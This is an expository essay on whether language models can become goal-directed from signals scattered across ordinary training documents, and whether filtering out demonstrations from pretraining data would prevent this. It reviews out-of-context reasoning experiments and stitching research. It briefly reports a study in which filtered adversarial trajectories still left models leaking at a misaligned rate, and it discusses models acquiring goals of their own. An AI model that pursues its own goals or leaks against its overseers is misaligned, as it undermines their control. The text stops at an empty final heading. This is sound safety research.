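# Goal-directedness learned from patterns spread across many training documents

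## The claim and the terms it needs

Goal-directedness is the capacity to choose actions for their expected effect on a goal, and to change them when the goal or the circumstances change. A large language model, a neural network that learns to continue text, might acquire this capacity from stories, manuals and transcripts in which someone pursues a goal. It might also acquire it from texts that don't show this, such as biographies that record what happened to people after they acted in certain ways, news reports that record the order of events, and textbooks that state which causes have which effects. Although each of these texts is harmless alone, together they may contain most of the information needed for planning, and a model trained on all of them may combine it.

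Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous corpus of documents. In finetuning, developers train it further on a smaller dataset, often to make it follow instructions. A "document" here is one unit of training text that a filter keeps or removes as a whole. The usual filter is a per-document classifier, which scores each document from its content alone and removes those that score too high. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has used a classifier to remove harmful text from a pretraining corpus. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens instead.

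### A strong claim and a weak one

A demonstration here is a document that shows an agent choosing and carrying out steps towards a goal. The strong claim is that a model trained on a corpus with no demonstrations can still become goal-directed. The weak claim is that removing the demonstrations reduces the model's goal-directedness by less than their share of the corpus suggests.

"Share" should mean share of the text that bears on goal pursuit, because most of a corpus (recipes, price lists, sports tables) has little to do with goals. Suppose demonstrations make up 60% of that text. If each document contributed separately to the ability, filtering out the demonstrations would remove about 60% of it. The weak claim predicts a smaller loss, because the remaining 40% supplies many of the same ingredients. The weak claim could hold even if the strong one fails, for instance if a model needs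 a few demonstrations to get started but gains little from additional ones.

No known experiment tests either claim at pretraining scale. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports the closest analogue to a test of the weak claim. Its experiment used trajectories, which are step-by-step records of an AI agent at work, some of them generated with adversarial intent. Models trained on the adversarial trajectories had a leaking rate of 24.9% in a test of misaligned behaviour. When the researchers cut every adversarial action out of the same trajectories, the rate was 24.6%. Trajectories that were benign from the start gave 15.5%, with a confidence interval that did not overlap either of the others. So removing the passages a filter would look for barely reduced the leaking that came from the adversarial data.

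That is suggestive, but it does not establish the weak claim. The leftover signal was inside each trajectory, whereas the claim concerns signals spread over many documents, and the experiment measured a tendency to leak rather than an ability to plan. The 15.5% also shows that most of the leaking did not depend on adversarial data.

### Who wants to filter behaviour out of pretraining

The case for such filters starts from an argument about imitation. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out that humans are agents, so a model that learns to continue human text learns to imitate agents, along with goals that the prompt may never mention. If this imitation is the source of the problem, an obvious remedy is to filter agents out of the training text.

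Two proposals go partway in that direction. *Building safer AI from the ground up*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests using existing language models to assess, filter and rewrite pretraining data, removing content such as deception and power-seeking. *AI Safety Proposal*, which a user posted on OpenAI's community forum (it is not an OpenAI proposal), would withhold the ideas of life and intrinsic value from a model so that it could not form a goal of preserving itself. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers ran a related filter that targeted talk about AI systems and flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data.

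None of these would remove every demonstration of goal pursuit, so the complete filter is partly a thought experiment. It is still worth considering because the narrower filters rest on the same assumption, that a model learns a behavior from the documents that show it.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes instead to keep the text and convert most sources into records of the form "someone claimed x", with the author and date attached. A statement of a goal then becomes evidence for the model to explain rather than a drive for it to adopt. The paper specifies what this conversion must achieve but does not offer a finished algorithm for it.

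The worry about filters has a precedent in work on facts. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) argues that a developer who deletes every statement of a dangerous fact may leave implicit evidence for it scattered across other documents. In its best-known experiment, a model trained only on distances to an unnamed city could identify the city as Paris. Extending the worry to goal-directedness is a considerable step, because the model would have to do more than infer a single value. It would have to learn a procedure and carry it out afresh on cases that no document mentions.

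### Three voyages

A toy example is a corpus of three documents about ships. The first describes a voyage from port A to B and then C. The second describes a different ship's voyage from C to D and then E. The third describes a voyage from A to F, where ships stop. No document gives a reason for sailing, shows anyone choosing a route to reach E, or mentions both A and E.

Now a user tells the model that a ship lies at A and has to reach E, and asks for the next port. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in the corpus would answer B half the time and F half the time, since one recorded ship left A for each. The right answer is B every time:

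P(next port = B | ship at A) = 1/2

P(next port = B | ship at A, later at E) = 1

The second line assumes that a ship at C can sail on to D however it got to C. No document contains that probability, so the model has to produce it by joining two reports at the port they share, which reinforcement learning researchers call stitching. If the user changes the destination to F, the answer has to change to match. An answer that changes with the goal while everything else stays fixed is about the simplest sign of goal-directedness.

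A classifier that looks for demonstrations would not flag any of these three logs, because a demonstration must include both the goal and the choice in the text, and these logs include neither. The captains surely meant to go where they went, so the logs are traces of goal pursuit, but the same is true of nearly everything humans write down.

The line is much harder to draw for biographies. "She moved to Vienna to study medicine" gives both a goal and a step towards it. A filter strict enough to remove that sentence would remove most biographies and much of history and fiction. A more lenient filter would leave in an enormous number of short demonstrations of goal-directedness. The strong claim, read strictly, is therefore about a corpus that would be very hard to build, and the weak claim seems to be the one that matters for any filter a developer would actually run.

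### What the harmless texts could supply

Goal-directedness has four parts: knowing what actions lead to, representing a goal, choosing actions that serve the goal, and replanning when blocked. Ordinary documents supply some of these more than others.

Knowledge of what actions lead to is the easy part. Cause-effect statements give it directly ("a ship that leaves this harbour at low tide runs aground"). Event reports give instances of it, but they record what followed, which is not always what would follow if someone chose to act. The report that ships stop at F may mean that no passage leads onward, or only that the cargo was for F. Biographies show effects over long periods, such as the results at fifty of a decision made at twenty.

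To represent a goal, a model must hold a description of a state that does not yet exist and let that description affect what comes next. Biographies are the best source of such descriptions because they constantly say what people wanted. Event reports name end states, as the account of the second voyage does with E, and cause-effect statements list effects that somebody might want, but neither says that anyone wants them. In practice, users do much of this work, since they can write the goal into the prompt.

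Choosing by the goal seems to be the part of goal-directedness that training documents support least. A cause-effect statement gives the outcome of an action, but choosing requires working back from the needed outcome to an action that produces it. Event reports make the choice meaningful by describing different actions with different outcomes, such as one ship leaving A for B and another leaving A for F, and the two ending up in different places. Biographies do the same with people who started out alike and fared differently. None of these texts has to state the rule that one should take the option that leads to the goal.

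The model might not need the rule. Bengio and colleagues describe planning as a special kind of reasoning that aims to predict which sequence of actions will be most successful. If that is right, choosing is largely prediction with the outcome held fixed, as in the second probability above, and pretraining teaches prediction. Whether real models go from predicting to choosing without demonstrations is an empirical question that the definition does not settle.

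Replanning requires more than the toy corpus contains. If port C closes, the model should tell the user that no recorded route reaches E. If a report of a voyage from B to D is added, the model should instead give the route A, B, D, E, which reaches the same goal another way. Event reports of detours and failures could teach this pattern, as could biographies, which often describe setbacks and second attempts. Cause-effect statements help the model work out what a blockage affects.

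A model can have some of the parts and lack others, which complicates any test. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched a language model's internal activations separately for its position, goal location and planned moves. They caution that a model that consistently fails at a task may lack ability rather than goal-directedness.

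### How a signal can be spread over documents

A distributed signal is information that a set of documents contains collectively but that no single document displays. Three kinds matter here because they differ in what they require of the model and the filter.

When each document is weak evidence, it shifts the odds only slightly, but the shifts accumulate. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.7 or 0.8, and each document reports one flip. A head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by 8/7, and a tail multiplies them by 2/3, so one flip is weak evidence. *Connecting the Dots*, which uses this task, reports that it takes at least 122 flips to tell the two probabilities apart with 90% confidence. A single biography in which careful preparation led to success is similarly weak evidence.

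With separate fragments, each document holds one link of a chain. In the voyage example, the log from A to C is complete and certain for that leg, but the model could not learn the way to E from any number of copies of it. The model also needs the other log, and it has to connect the two.

A signal is joint-only if no single document gives any information about the hidden quantity, but several together determine it. Let a, b and c each be 0 or 1, with every combination equally likely at first. One document contains the statement that a + b is odd, and another contains the statement that a + b + c is even. The first statement doesn't involve c, and the second alone leaves c equally likely to be 0 or 1. Together they imply that c is 1. Another task in *Connecting the Dots* is a harder version of this puzzle, with more variables and many such sums.

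Ordinary prose probably carries mostly weak evidence and separate fragments, since people seldom write riddles like a + b + c. For goal-directedness, accounts of many lives and events could provide weak evidence that people who want something tend to take steps that lead to it, while separate fragments would supply the particular steps. Joint-only signals matter as a limiting case because each document by itself carries no information about the hidden quantity, so no improvement to a per-document classifier could detect it.

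### Knowing about goals, acting on one, having one

Three outcomes are easy to confuse. A model may be able to explain goals, for example that a captain bound for E wants to get there and that a closed port would disrupt the plan. It may be able to act on a goal that someone gives it, so that when told to get a ship from A to E, it answers B, and it changes its answer when the destination changes. Or it may have a goal of its own, so that it tries to reach E across many situations, including ones where nobody has mentioned E or where the user wants something else.

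The strong and weak claims concern acting on a given goal. Knowing about goals is too low a bar, since almost any model that has learned from human text will meet it, and having a goal of its own is a further step that needs separate evidence. Usage in the literature differs. Bengio and colleagues call an agent goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. On that definition, a model that has only learned to match the distribution of human text is not goal-directed. But they add that people can use such a model in a goal-directed way by writing a goal into the prompt at each step and carrying out whatever the model predicts a person with that goal would do. They note that developers typically add goal-directedness later, through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning.

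A model that has a goal and a model that only acts as if it has one can behave in much the same way. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) discusses possible markers of agentic behaviour, such as how a model responds when told that humans will change its goal, and warns that these markers should also rise when a model is merely predicting what some agent would do. It suggests comparing the model's scores with those of humans. A model that scores far higher is probably doing more than predicting a human, though it might still be predicting something unusually agentic.

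People who propose filters worry mostly about models with goals of their own. A filter on demonstrations would address this indirectly, by making the model bad at pursuing any goal, including its own. This works only if the model does not learn the ability from the remaining documents.

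## Inferring a hidden fact from many documents

To learn goal-directedness from scattered documents, a model must be able to learn something that no single document states. Researchers can test this ability separately by choosing a fact, writing documents that depend on it without stating it, training a model on them, and asking the model for the fact. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) describes out-of-context reasoning as reaching a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning does not appear in the context window, the text available to the model as it answers. In the inductive kind, the model draws the conclusion from many training examples.

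*Connecting the Dots* defines the inductive kind formally. Let z be the hidden quantity, which the paper calls a latent. One random process, φ_T, generates training documents from z, and a different one, φ_E, generates test questions Q from it:

d₁, d₂, …, dₙ ~ φ_T(z)

Q ~ φ_E(z)

The researchers finetune a model on the documents and then ask it the questions without including the documents in the prompt. The questions differ in form from the documents, and the model can do well on them only if it has learned z.

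*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes a similar ability that is easy to mistake for this one, in which a model explains new observations using a fact stated outright in an earlier training document. A filter could have removed that document, but in the inductive case no single document states the fact, so there is none to remove.

### Five unnamed cities

In the Locations experiment, the hidden facts were the identities of five cities: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Each had a label such as "City 50337", and each document gave either the distance or the compass direction between a labelled city and a known city. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the labelled city, so that the model could not get the answer from a near neighbour. The researchers also added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance and rounded the result, in case the model had memorised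 the true distance in pretraining.

The training documents compared each hidden city with 500 known ones, using two types of question and five phrasings of each, which makes 5,000 documents per city. Comparisons among the hidden cities added 45 more for each, bringing the count to 5,045 per city and 25,225 in total.

Even with the added error, the distance in one document narrows the city's location to a ring that covers less than 5% of the Earth's surface. But the ring contains many cities, so it takes several rings around different known cities to identify the right one.

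The researchers finetuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 ten times, with new labels and phrasings each time. When they asked for distances to distant cities missing from the training documents, the average error was 283 km. The models did worse on cities less than 2,000 km away, probably because they had never had to produce such short distances.

When asked to name the city behind a label, the models gave the right name 56% of the time. They could also pick the right country from a list that included its neighbours. The researchers then asked about food, offering one correct dish and four from nearby countries. The models put 57% of their probability on the correct dish, compared with 20% for random guessing. No finetuning document mentioned food, so the models had to connect the label with what they had learned about France or Japan in pretraining.

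The task was easier than it sounds because every training document began with a note explaining that a GPS company had assigned codes to real cities and that the assistant had access to the real names. The documents never revealed which city a code stood for, but they did reveal that it stood for a real city, which is a kind of hint that ordinary text rarely includes.

The researchers also chose famous cities on purpose. When the hidden city was Ankara, finetuned GPT-3.5 models identified it as Istanbul, even when the documents included distances to nearby Turkish cities. The models could distinguish London from Paris, but not Paris from a small French city. Apparently the distances narrowed down the region, and the models then favored familiar city names within it.

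### Coins, functions and parities

The other four tasks in *Connecting the Dots* differ in how the documents convey the hidden information. Of these, only Coins relies on weak evidence. Each document reports one flip of one of four coins. Two coins are fair, one is biased towards heads, and one is equally biased towards tails. The bias was 0.7 in half of the training runs and 0.8 in the other half. With 1,500 documents per coin, the models had ample evidence to tell a bias of 0.7 from one of 0.8.

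When the researchers asked whether a coin's bias was 0.7 or 0.8, every model favored 0.8. Models trained on 0.8 favored it more strongly, and the researchers could use the strength of that preference to correctly classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. The models had therefore learned about the bias from the documents, even though half of them would have given the wrong answer. They also exaggerated the biases, predicting heads about 97% of the time for a coin that landed heads 80% of the time in the documents. The researchers don't know why, but they suspect either the earlier training that turned these models into chat assistants or some undisclosed feature of OpenAI's finetuning service.

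In Functions, each document gives one input and one output of a function with a meaningless six-letter name. If the input is 19 and the output is 6, the function might divide by three and round down, or it might subtract 13, so the model needs several documents to find the rule. After training on 19 functions, GPT-3.5 could write correct code for most of the simple ones. It could also give an input that would produce a stated output, although it had only been trained to predict outputs from inputs.

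The failures in Functions are hard to explain. GPT-3.5 correctly defined x − 1 about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5, often answering x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead. In a separate run it did well on functions such as x + 883, so large constants were not the problem. That run is also evidence against the idea that the model only recognises functions it has often seen defined. Combining two learned functions was harder. The models beat the baseline by 6% when applying one function to the output of another and by 20% when adding or subtracting outputs, even after the researchers had trained them on such combinations of other functions.

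In all the tasks so far, the model can connect what it infers to a label such as "City 50337". Mixture of Functions has no such label. For each run, the researchers chose two functions out of five. Each document showed three inputs and outputs of one of the two, without naming it or hinting that there were two. The models learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly, but they did poorly at picking the two functions from a list, though still better than the baseline. Of all the tasks, this one most resembles ordinary text, in which patterns seldom come with names, and the models were weakest here at stating what they had learned.

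Parity Learning, the harder relative of the odd-and-even puzzle in section 1, comes closest to a joint-only signal. There are eight variables, each equal to 0 or 1, and each document reports whether a sum of four to six of them is odd or even. A smaller version has four variables and three documents:

w + x + y is even

w + x + z is even

w + y + z is odd

Any one or two of these documents leave w equally likely to be 0 or 1. The sums in all three documents add up to 3w + 2x + 2y + 2z, which must be odd because two of the sums are even and one is odd. Since 2x, 2y and 2z are always even, 3w must be odd, so w is 1.

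On average, finetuned GPT-3.5 models assigned 80% probability to the correct values of the variables, compared with 50% for guessing. They could also use the values in new settings, for example to predict which of two words a short program would print.

The actual documents were somewhat easier than the toy version. The researchers let a variable appear more than once in a sum, and a variable that appears twice cancels out. If sums of four, five and six terms were equally common, about 6% of the 32,000 documents, or nearly 2,000, reduced to a single variable and so revealed its value. The result still shows inference from indirect statements, but it isn't a clean test of whether a model can use a signal that no single document contains.

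### How much the scores show

A model might answer "x + 14" because people often write functions like that, or "Paris" because Paris is famous. To account for this, the researchers usually compared the score with a baseline from shuffled prompts, which kept the target answer but asked about a different label. This baseline measures how often the model gives that answer regardless of the question. A model that always names one of the 19 functions will score 1/19 on average, about 5%. For the multiple-choice questions in Locations, they used the model before finetuning as the baseline. Average performance beat the baseline on all five tasks, though not on every question. For instance, GPT-3.5 could tell which way a coin was biased but could not tell biased coins from fair ones.

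Another possibility is that the model memorises the documents and works out the hidden fact only when asked about it. To check how plausible this was, the researchers put up to 200 of the documents into GPT-3.5's prompt, without finetuning it or letting it reason in writing. It essentially failed on Locations, Coins and Parity Learning. On the two function tasks it beat the baseline but did worse than the finetuned models. If GPT-3.5 can't work out the answer with the documents in its prompt, it is unlikely to do so by recalling them, so the inference probably happened during finetuning. Evans also thinks this is possible, since a model may do part of the reasoning as it learns to compress its training data.

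The comparison with prompting is uneven because the finetuned models had seen thousands of relevant documents, far more than the prompts contained. However, the number of examples is probably not the main reason for the gap, since increasing the documents in the prompt from 10 to 200 hardly helped.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers ran on both. They left out Functions because finetuning GPT-4 was expensive. On Coins, Mixture of Functions and Parity Learning, GPT-4 was no better at the training task, so its advantage on the questions did not come simply from fitting the documents more closely. This is some evidence that the ability grows with scale, but OpenAI has not disclosed how the two models differ. With Llama 3, an open model from Meta, the larger version was not always better. On Parity Learning, the version with 8 billion parameters was better than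 the 70-billion version at stating the variables' values, but worse at using them in code.

The researchers called the ability unreliable and sensitive to the wording of prompts. They thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to show it in situations that matter for safety, which would require much more complex inferences. They also said pretraining could be a harder setting because real corpora contain so much irrelevant text, although the greater variety of documents might help. No known study repeats the five tasks on the leading models of 2026, so it's unclear how far the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 has continued.

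### What finetuning changes inside the network

Later work has mostly used smaller open models, whose internals researchers can inspect. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, ran Locations and Functions on Google's Gemma 3 12B. They finetuned it with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices called adapters. With adapters in every layer, the model showed almost no ability to infer the hidden fact in either task. With an adapter in just one layer, it often learned the function 3x + 2 well enough to answer questions about it, and it had some success with Tokyo when that layer was near the middle of the network. The researchers think the restriction probably helped by preventing the model from overfitting to the training documents.

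This is at best a partial replication. It shows that the original result was not limited to OpenAI's models, but also that an ordinary choice in the finetuning setup can almost eliminate the ability.

Using a single adapter let the researchers see what the finetuning had done. An adapter can respond differently to every piece of text, but these adapters shifted the network's activations (the numbers it computes as it reads) along almost the same line on a training example and on an unrelated passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French fleet. A steering vector has a similar effect. It is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The researchers therefore replaced the adapter with a trained steering vector, which they added wherever the label appeared. The model could then answer questions about the city or function roughly as well as with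 the adapter, or better.

Wang and colleagues suggest, in what they call a fuzzy hypothesis, that the original model already represents the hidden concept and has circuits that use it. Finetuning would then find a shift from the meaningless label to that representation. If so, the distance documents only help the model select Paris from among the places it already represents, without teaching it anything about Paris. That would also explain the Istanbul error, since a famous city presumably has a stronger representation than a less famous one nearby.

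Some of their evidence fits this less neatly. For a label that stands for London, the trained vectors hardly resembled the obvious shift, which is the difference between the model's activations for "London" and for the label. They also differed from one training run to the next. When the researchers looked at which words the vector for Tokyo made more likely, they found no readable meaning. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, also from 2025, extends the steering-vector account to models that describe their own trained behaviour.

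An even more restrictive experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) added new words to Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and trained only the vectors that represent those words. The training statements placed the new words in an order, made some of them equal, or made one a subset of another. The researchers then tested the models on relations that followed from these statements.

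With only the minimum information needed to derive the answers, Llama and Mistral both averaged 45% accuracy. This is between the two baselines of 39% and 50%, so the result is inconclusive. With more varied statements, including examples of relations that do not hold, Llama reached 65% and Mistral 60%, against baselines of about 50%. The models did better on pairs that were further apart in the order, even though deducing those step by step would take longer. This is easier to explain if training had put the words at rough positions along a scale the model already had.

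### Whether pretraining can build the concept

If finetuning mostly selects from concepts a model already has, those concepts must come from pretraining, so the claim about goal-directedness has to hold there too. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small models from scratch on geometric statements about 5,075 real cities. A typical document was "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769", while others gave angles, triangle areas, or whether two line segments cross. The documents identified cities only by code numbers and never gave coordinates, and the models had no earlier training that could help them recognise the cities.

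The models nevertheless formed something like a map. When a model was trained on one kind of statement, Park could usually recover the cities' coordinates with a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to a network's activations to read out a quantity. In a model trained on all seven kinds, a world map was visible even without the probe. Here the model had nothing to select from, so it must have built the map from statements that each involved only a few cities.

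Variety mattered here too. A model trained only on whether segments cross failed to learn the task, but learned it when the researchers added any one of the other kinds of statement. Park guesses that the easier statements lead the model to organise the cities in a way that helps it learn the harder task. Similarly, in ordinary corpora, one type of document might not help a model learn an ability unless other types are present.

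Adding new places after pretraining was less successful. Park finetuned the seven-task model on 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, using one kind of statement at a time. After finetuning on angles, the model could use the new cities in all the tasks, but after finetuning on distances, it could use them only for distances. That seems at odds with Locations, where training on distances and directions was enough for the model to answer questions about food. One likely reason for the difference is that the model in Locations could attach a label to a city it already represented, while an invented city required a new representation.

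Real text also contains this sort of scattered signal. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) reports that the distance between two places largely determines how often their names occur together in text, and that this is enough to produce map-like representations. The paper proves the result for simple word-embedding models, which represent each word as a fixed vector, and finds that the predictions also hold for larger language models. It also finds that the geometry survives considerable disturbance of the word statistics. If many pairs of words each carry a little of the map, filtering out some of the documents may leave most of it in place.

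*World Properties without World Models* (2026) shows how indirect the clues can be. In word embeddings, the names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", and the names of western places are closer to those of American universities. For many single words, a place name's closeness to the word correlates with the place's latitude or longitude, by up to 0.45, although none of the words is a coordinate. Word embeddings contain this information without doing any reasoning, so a probe that can read coordinates from a language model's activations does not show that the model worked out a map or uses one.

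A model might also navigate well, at least on familiar kinds of trips, without having recovered the hidden structure behind its training documents. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) describes models trained on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi rides. These models usually found the shortest route between two intersections, but the street map that the researchers reconstructed from their outputs looked little like the real one.

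In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) studied how dependable the process is. They pretrained 278 small models on city statements, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The models' pretraining losses, which measure how badly a model predicts its training text, all ended up within a 5% band. They then finetuned each model to compute a new kind of angle, using examples whose cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them, and tested it on examples that mixed the two. The best accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 7% to 50%, and 216 of the 278 models did no better than chance.

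To check that the internal map was responsible, the researchers gave some models the true coordinates directly. Accuracy rose from 17% to 90%, while shuffled coordinates made no difference. Training a poor model's activations to match those of a good one also improved it, but training it to match the good model's outputs had no effect. So two models trained on the same documents can predict them about equally well but differ greatly in how usable their maps are. Testing whether scattered documents produce an ability would require pretraining several models, because one failure could be due to an unlucky random seed.

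In something close to a filtering experiment, the same researchers pretrained other models on a corpus with no statements relating cities in the Americas to cities elsewhere. These models formed two separate maps. When finetuning later supplied the missing statements, the maps blurred into each other without joining, and in 25 attempts no model generalised across the two groups of cities. The researchers could join the maps only by copying the internal representation of a model that had learned both groups together.

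A per-document classifier could enforce this separation, since a statement that mentions cities from both groups is easy to recognise. In this small artificial world, filtering documents one at a time prevented an inference, and finetuning did not undo the effect. The filtering worked because only one recognisable type of document could link the groups. Ordinary text links places in countless ways, including shared spellings such as "centred".

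### From hidden facts to choosing

The models in these experiments had to infer cities, biases, functions and positions on a map. Goal-directedness is a way of using such information, and only two of the tests in *Connecting the Dots* come close to measuring it. In one of the Coins questions, the model had to bet either 25 or 75 on heads to maximise its expected winnings. This required choosing based on the bias it had inferred, and the GPT-4 models did well. In Functions, the model had to run a function backwards, which is a simple case of working back from a wanted outcome to something that produces it. Section 1 identified this as the hard part of choosing.

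Neither skill seems to have come from the finetuning documents. Some of the coin documents report a flip as the success or failure of a bet, but they don't show anyone deciding how much to stake. The researchers suggest that the models could invert functions because they had learned how to in pretraining. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had almost certainly been trained on a vast number of demonstrations before finetuning. The tests show that a model which can already choose will use facts it has inferred from scattered documents. This is worrying for anyone trying to hide those facts, but the tests provide little evidence about where the ability to choose comes from.

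Park's models were trained from scratch, but each training document was a solved example of one of the tasks they learned. The equivalent for goal-directedness would be a corpus full of demonstrations. In the notation of *Connecting the Dots*, a test of the strong claim would need z to be the rule of taking the option that leads to the goal, and the training documents would have to depend on that rule without showing anyone follow it. Ships' logs and biographies may be documents of that kind, but nobody is known to have trained a model on them and then tested whether it can choose the option that leads to a goal.

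## Joining fragments into a plan inside the model's weights

To name the next port on the way from A to E, a model must combine two of the logs in section 1, one running from A through B to C and the other from C through D to E. It could write out the whole route before answering, as the next section discusses. A harder test requires it to name the next port immediately, so that any joining has to happen inside its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The evidence on this comes from small models that learned either to move through mazes or to write paths through an artificial network of places.

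### Learning to reach goals by imitation

Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, examined methods that learn to reach goals purely by imitation. Such a method picks a state from a recorded trajectory, the action the agent took there, and a later state from the same trajectory. It trains a network to produce that action when given the first state and, as the goal, the later one. The first voyage yields the example "at A, bound for C, go to B".

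The method treats every place the ship reached as a goal, so it doesn't matter whether the captain meant to reach C. A model can therefore learn goal-reaching from a log that never mentions a purpose, at least towards places that appear in the log. Nobody relabels text this way when pretraining a language model, but a report that gives the outcome before the story, as a headline does, has much the same form.

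Other methods in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act for reward, rely on dynamic programming. They estimate how far each state is from the goal from the estimates for the states that follow it. If D is one leg from E, then C is two legs away, B is three and A is four. This works even when the legs come from different logs, so these methods can stitch, at least in small problems where the trajectories cross.

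Researchers use "stitching" to mean several abilities, including choosing a rare short route over a common long one. Ghugare and colleagues study only the ability to reach a goal from a state when no single trajectory contains both but pieces of several trajectories connect them. They treat this as a kind of generalisation, because the state and goal always come from the same trajectory in training but may come from different ones in testing.

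To define which new pairs count, they combine the policies (rules for choosing actions) that produced the trajectories. Let β_h be the policy behind one group of trajectories, where h stands for anything the record leaves out, such as the captain's orders. The combined policy is

β(a | s) = Σ_h β_h(a | s) · p(h | s)

where p(h | s) is the probability that a trajectory passing through state s came from policy β_h. This describes a sailor who, at every port, picks at random one of the ships that sailed on from there and stays with it for a single leg. The stitching gap is the difference between a model's success on journeys this sailor could make and its success on journeys within one trajectory.

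The sailor can make journeys that appear in none of the recorded trajectories, even though in the long run the sailor visits each port as often as the recorded ships did. In an example with five states, one policy always goes from state 2 to 3 to 5, and the other from 1 to 3 to 4. A sailor who starts at 2 will reach 3 and then go on to 4 half of the time, yet no trajectory contains both 2 and 4. More data from the same two policies would only repeat these two paths, so even an infinite dataset would not include a journey from 2 to 4.

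Imitation could still succeed despite this argument, but success isn't guaranteed. Standard learning theory guarantees good performance on new examples drawn in the same way as the training examples, and the journey from 2 to 4 isn't one of these. The data still contain everything needed to work out the route, and a network might happen to find it.

The researchers trained Decision Transformers on a problem of this shape, and some reached the goal for the wrong reason. A Decision Transformer reads the recent states and actions together with the goal and outputs the next action. (A transformer is the type of neural network behind current language models.) In the three of ten training runs that succeeded, the network had learned to take one particular action from the starting state whatever the goal was, and that action happened to be right. In the other seven, it had learned to take one particular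 action for that goal in every state, which was wrong. After the researchers changed the data so that the right action from the starting state depended on the goal, all ten runs failed. On a slightly larger problem, the same change reduced the number of successful runs from ten out of ten to none.

The voyages resemble the changed version because ships left A for both B and F, so a model that ignores the destination can't be right about both.

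### Mazes that require a join

Earlier papers disagreed about whether imitation can stitch, partly because of the usual test, a set of mazes designed to require stitching. Ghugare and colleagues found that most of its test journeys already appeared within single training trajectories. They therefore collected new data in the same mazes, confining each data-collecting policy to its own region, with only a small overlap between regions. The test journeys started in one region and ended in another.

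These six tasks used two agents, a ball and a simulated ant, each in three maze sizes. The researchers tested the Decision Transformer and a simpler imitation method called RvS, which uses an ordinary fully connected network, with five random seeds each. Both did poorly. Giving the Decision Transformer ten times as much data on the ball mazes hardly helped, and adding layers made no difference. However, these networks were tiny, with three layers in the standard one, so the result is weak evidence about what happens at the scale of a language model.

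Changing the training examples helped more. For an example with state s, action a and goal g, the researchers looked for a state close to g in another trajectory, then replaced g with a later state from that trajectory. In the voyages, the example "at A, bound for C, go to B" would become "at A, bound for E, go to B", because the second log passes from C to E. The new example is correct even though nobody recorded a voyage from A to E.

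This temporal data augmentation improved RvS on five of the six mazes. Across ten environments, including some where the agent saw only images, it raised performance by up to 2.5 times. The method requires a way to tell which states are close together. Each use makes only one join, so a route assembled from many pieces would need more than one use. The researchers prove that, if nearby states have similar futures, one use approximates an agent that switches trajectories once.

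The augmentation joins the fragments before training, so it is not evidence that the network can join them by itself. It does suggest that the network may need little extra information. In a text corpus, a gazetteer entry such as "cargo for E can leave from A by way of B" would supply the same information as the altered example. A filter that removes demonstrations would probably keep this entry because it only states a fact.

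### What next-word prediction learns about routes

In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the next word in a language made of paths. They generated a network of nodes joined by one-way links, then wrote each training sequence as a source, a target and a valid path between them. For example, a path from A to C through B would be written "A C A B C". In the test, the model received only a source and a target and had to write a valid path.

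Two tables are enough to do this perfectly. The adjacency table records which nodes link directly to which others. The true reachability table records which nodes can reach each target through any number of links. At each step, the model should choose a node that is adjacent to the current one and can reach the target. The researchers prove that a single-layer transformer can hold both tables and use them this way if its internal vectors are large enough for the number of nodes. The proof leaves open whether training finds this solution.

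The model can learn reachability only from its training sequences, which show only part of the true reachability. Wang, Shen and colleagues define observed reachability by counting a node as reaching target t if some training sequence with target t has that node on its path, anywhere after the source. Source nodes don't count because the prompt supplies them, so the model never has to choose them as a next step.

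To see what training does with this information, the researchers analysed a simplified transformer with one layer that always attends to the target. Its prediction depends on two tables of scores, M and V:

P(next = k | at i, target t) = exp(M(i,k) + V(t,k)) / Σ_ℓ exp(M(i,ℓ) + V(t,ℓ))

M(i,k) measures how well k fits as the next node after i, and V(t,k) measures how well k fits as a step towards t. If M matched adjacency and V matched true reachability, the formula would select the right nodes.

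Training lowers the loss, L. Let N(i,t,k) be the number of times that node k follows node i in sequences with target t, and let N(i,t) be the same count for all next nodes together. The effect of a score in V on the loss is

∂L/∂V(t,k) = Σ_i N(i,t) · P(next = k | at i, target t) − Σ_i N(i,t,k)

The first sum is how often the model predicts k on the way to t, and the second is how often k actually appears there. When the first is larger, training lowers V(t,k). If k never appears as a step towards t, the second sum is zero while the first stays above zero, so training keeps lowering V(t,k). This happens whether k is a dead end or a good way to reach t that no sequence shows.

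### The voyages again

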